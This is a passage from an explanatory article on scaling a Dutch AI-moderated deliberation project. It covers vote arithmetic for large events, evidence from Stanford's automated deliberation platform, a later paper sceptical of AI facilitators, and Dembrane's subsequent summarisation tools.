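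The method also differs from Common Ground in that participants judged answers individually and did not discuss them, and discussion was what mattered most to the Dutch team. OpenAI itself lists this kind of limitation, noting that people judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles, and that future work would need to allow more time for deliberation. Small-group discussion is one way to provide that, but OpenAI did not propose using Common Ground.

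OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. Moats and Ganguly found that OpenAI had involved members of the Case Law and Remesh teams (Remesh is the platform behind Collective Dialogues), and possibly others. There is no documented case of OpenAI using the Dutch prototype. The project could have influenced OpenAI informally, since Lee said OpenAI had worked with the teams partly to learn and be inspired. Dembrane took its work to subjects other than AI.

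## Limits to scaling and later evidence on AI moderators

The largest known test of Deliberation at Scale had 449 participants. To grow far beyond that, the team would have had to solve three separate problems: running thousands of live groups at once, combining the statements those groups produced, and keeping each discussion good without a human facilitator.

Apart from the clunky chatbot facilitators, the limits the team is known to have mentioned mostly concern people and places rather than capacity. Team members told Moats and Ganguly that the public can't be expected to know a lot about both AI and how government works, so the results might have to serve as the start of a conversation with local government. There is no record of the team naming a maximum number of users, so any estimate of how far the process could grow is an inference from the final test.

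### Running many live groups

Splitting 449 people into groups of three or four takes about 112 to 150 video calls. The groups don't depend on one another while they talk, so adding more mostly requires more computing power. The Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy says its platform is designed for an unlimited number of participants in simultaneous small groups. Laude's *Deliberation at National Scale*, a Harvard and MIT project, aims to let millions of people talk at once. These are design goals, not test results, but nothing in the final test suggests that the number of video calls would be the hardest constraint.

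Departures are harder to handle. If each person has a 10% chance of leaving early, about 24% of groups of three would shrink to a pair, and about 3% would have one person left or nobody. With 150 groups, about four conversations would fail, and an organiser could repair those by hand. With 15,000 groups, about 420 would fail, so the software would have to move stranded people into new groups automatically. A larger event makes that easier in one respect, because somebody else is always waiting for a partner.

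### Combining the statements

Adding participants does not help with the thin voting in the final test. If each person adds *s* statements and casts *v* votes, then *N* people produce *N* × *s* statements and *N* × *v* votes, so each statement gets an average of *v* ÷ *s* votes regardless of *N*. IO+'s figures give about 1.34 statements and 15.2 votes per person, or about 11 votes per statement. At the same rates, ten times as many people would produce 6,020 statements and 68,350 votes, which is still about 11 votes per statement.

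To give every statement 100 votes, each person would have to cast about 134 votes. At ten seconds a vote, that would take 22 minutes, about as long as one of the conversations at the later event in Eindhoven. This is possible, but it would make the evening as much a survey as a discussion.

The calculation assumes that the number of statements grows in proportion to the number of participants. But participants did not write all the statements, and a fixed set of opening statements would not grow. Even if participants wrote only just over half of the 602 statements, the average would rise with the size of the event but never pass 23.

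Merging duplicates would help more, because people in a large crowd often submit the same ideas. If ten times as many people produced only twice as many distinct statements, each statement would receive about 57 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 process in which 1,000 Americans spent two weeks submitting and ranking statements about making AI safe for the public. After moderation and the removal of duplicates, the voting pool held only 136 statements, according to the Citizens Foundation (2023). At Common Ground's rate of voting, each statement in a pool of that size would receive about 112 votes.

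Only 44 of the 136 statements came from participants, but they included the five most popular. An organiser who refused new statements to keep the pool small would have lost those five. Merging statements is also risky. "AI should warn people before giving medical advice" and "AI should refuse to give medical advice" are both cautious statements about the same subject, but software that merged them would record an agreement that nobody had expressed.

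The organisers could also choose which statements to show. In the final test, five votes on each of the 602 statements would have used 3,010 votes. The remaining 3,825 could have given the 38 most promising statements another 100 each. With ten times as many people, a shortlist of the same length would get about 1,000 further votes per statement, so adding participants would make the results more precise.

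But five votes are a crude filter. A statement with 90% support would fail to get five out of five about 41% of the time. If people were evenly split on all 6,020 statements at the larger event, about 188 would still get five out of five by chance. A large event would therefore need several rounds of elimination before the final vote.

Choosing what to show also gives some participants a bigger audience than others. Dragan, Botvinick and Summerfield (2026) describe broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality as aims that often trade off at scale. With a shortlist, for example, everyone can still submit a statement, but an early vote by five strangers decides whether most people see it.

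### Moderating without a human

The most substantial evidence on discussion without a human facilitator comes from Stanford's platform. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports on a 2021 national online deliberation about climate and energy. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, drew two representative samples of Americans. One sample of 962 people deliberated in 104 groups, while a control group of 661 answered essentially the same survey questions without deliberating. Both samples completed the survey in early August, in late September and again about a year later.

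The automated moderator ran the speaking queue and the agenda, limited each turn to 45 seconds, nudged people who had not spoken and intervened when someone used uncivil language. At important points, it polled the group, for example on whether they had discussed a proposal enough. The researchers call the platform "AI-assisted" because the group makes these decisions itself.

Participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. The researchers looked more closely at 27 questions on which at least 15% of each party had started at opposite extremes. On 22 of these, participants' views changed significantly compared with the control group's. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear plants.

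Some effects were still present a year later. Participants who considered climate important were much more likely than other participants to want Democrats to control Congress, while in the control group the importance of climate made almost no difference. The researchers found no such gap between participants and controls for crime, which the groups had not discussed. This makes it less likely that participants were simply more political than the controls.

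This is much stronger evidence of opinion change than anything on record from Common Ground, but it reflects the whole event, including balanced briefing materials and expert panels that the control group didn't receive. The study had no groups with human moderators, so it can't show how much the AI moderator contributed or whether a person would have done better. It does show that people can change their minds on divisive questions, and move closer to their opponents, without a human facilitator in the room.

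The researchers also report that participants rated the platform at least as highly as other people had rated projects with human moderators. The ratings are not directly comparable because the participants and events were different. Rappler's participants, by contrast, preferred the human moderators. Still, the Stanford ratings show that people who have agreed to take part don't generally find an automated moderator intolerable.

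A reporter for Democracy Technologies watched the same platform in use at Meta's forum on AI chatbots in October 2023, just over a week after Common Ground's final test. A recorded voice announced the topics to rooms of 8 to 12 people. Many didn't realise they could end their 45-second speaking turns early, so the group often sat in silence when a human moderator could have moved things along. Some kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated nudges. The reporter still saw enough substantial discussion to expect such platforms to last, and thought a small team could run them at very low cost.

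These problems resemble the complaints from Common Ground, where each silent participant mattered more because the groups were smaller. But the Stanford evidence applies poorly to Common Ground, whose participants may not have had briefing materials as Stanford's did. Stanford's moderator also mostly follows fixed rules, while Common Ground's relied on language models, which can fail in ways that fixed rules can't. Moats and Ganguly report that one of OpenAI's grant teams found language models too deferential to ask tough follow-up questions.

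*Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, tests an AI that does engage with the content of an online discussion. Between rounds, the AI drafts consensus statements for participants to vote on and suggests what to discuss next. The researchers found that this made conversations more nuanced, that participants preferred these conversations, and that the effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views. This suggests that a language model can contribute more than timekeeping, though working between rounds is easier than deciding when to interrupt a live call.

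### Theuns's later position

In July 2026, Theuns, Chwalisz and colleagues published a paper that was much more sceptical of AI moderators. Writing for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, they argue that deliberation should make people better at deliberating as well as produce recommendations. They borrow a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer, who calls a tool "complementary" if people keep the skill when the tool is gone, as they keep arithmetic after training with an abacus, and "competitive" if the skill fades.

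The paper applies this to three levels of automation. Participants lose almost no practice when AI transcribes, translates or captions. A first-pass summary does some of their work for them, but may be worthwhile if they can question and revise it. Handing over to AI the facilitation, or the work of making sense of a discussion together, removes the activity that makes the exercise deliberation. The paper therefore lists replacing the facilitator as a competitive use of AI. It favours transcription that frees a facilitator from taking notes, and private prompts that help a beginner notice who has not spoken.

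Part of the argument is about quality, with Stanford's equal speaking times as the main example. Some people need longer to make a point, some listen for most of a session before speaking, and two people may need a quick exchange to clear something up. One facilitator warned that rigid limits could make people anxious or silence them. The authors also ask how an AI would handle someone bursting into tears, which they say is fairly common in deliberations.

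The Stanford results weaken this objection but do not eliminate it. Groups with 45-second turns still changed their views a great deal, so the limits did not prevent useful discussion overall. But a minority may have withdrawn, as the silent participants at Meta's forum did, and an average might not show this.

The deeper argument, which would hold even if AI moderated perfectly, is that democratic societies need more citizens who can guide a difficult conversation, and people don't learn this while a machine does it for them. The authors apply the same standard to professional facilitators, who should gradually step back as a group learns to manage itself. By that standard, one point in favour of Stanford's platform is that it has the group decide when to move on. It is unknown whether participants could later run a discussion without it. A study could test this by giving some groups an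 AI moderator and others a novice facilitator with private prompts, then having both sets of groups hold a session without help. The authors acknowledge that many tools have not been tested this way and call for ways to measure the skills involved.

The shortage of facilitators is the most serious difficulty for the authors' position, and they call it a real bottleneck. They want to train citizens as facilitators, which would mean training one participant in ten for groups of ten. Common Ground's groups of three would require one in three, although three people may manage with little more than a good opening question. If the realistic alternative to an AI moderator is no discussion at all, refusing the software also means people lose the chance to practise listening and giving reasons.

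The argument is therefore most convincing for assemblies that meet repeatedly and can afford facilitators, and least convincing for a single evening with 449 strangers. The authors nearly make this point themselves, since they expect fifty people meeting over many weekends to get more thorough practice than a thousand in a short online session.

The paper never mentions the 2023 tests, and Theuns is one of its four authors, so it is hard to read as his verdict on Common Ground. Dembrane sells the kind of tool that the paper favours, which is another possible reason for the change of emphasis, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

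### Dembrane after the grant

Dembrane's later product, like its earlier tool for recordings, analyses what people said and leaves them to run the discussion. In a promotional interview with Innovation Origins (2024), team lead Bram Delisse called the technology "extremely scalable by design" but expected it to be harder to spread the belief that a whole community is worth listening to. Delisse also saw a risk that people in power would use the tool to learn about a community without acting on its ideas. The company then had five full-time employees and one part-timer. According to IO+'s *Empowering every voice*, it joined 12 other European organisations in a €3 million research project on AI and democracy, which the European Commission agreed to fund.

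A citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, used the tool. Its forty participants deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each received a facilitator-reviewed summary in their own language, so that the group could revise its ideas from a common starting point. Dembrane's co-founder Evelien Nieuwenburg worked closely with the facilitators throughout to make sure the platform captured the discussions correctly.

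The assembly had forty participants, less than a tenth of the number in the final test, so it provides little evidence about large crowds. Its difficulty was language, which had also caused trouble for other grant teams. Seven languages make 21 possible pairs, and interpreting for all of them in small groups would be expensive. The tool reduced that work but still relied on facilitators and on close attention from a co-founder, which Dembrane could not give to a thousand assemblies at once.

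Dembrane is also trying to combine ideas without counting votes. In a research preview, its software links arguments with similar meanings and draws them as a network, with unusual arguments at the edges and those that combine several topics near the centre. This avoids the problem of having too few votes, but similarity doesn't necessarily mean agreement, since two people with opposite views on a question may use nearly the same words.

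A Ukrainian group tested the tool in May 2026. Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026) reports that the tool reduced the workload of participants and the moderator, who could concentrate on the discussion instead of taking notes. But the wording of the organisers' instructions led the tool to favour majority opinions, and minority views disappeared from the results. The organisers concluded that a separate instruction is needed to protect minority views.
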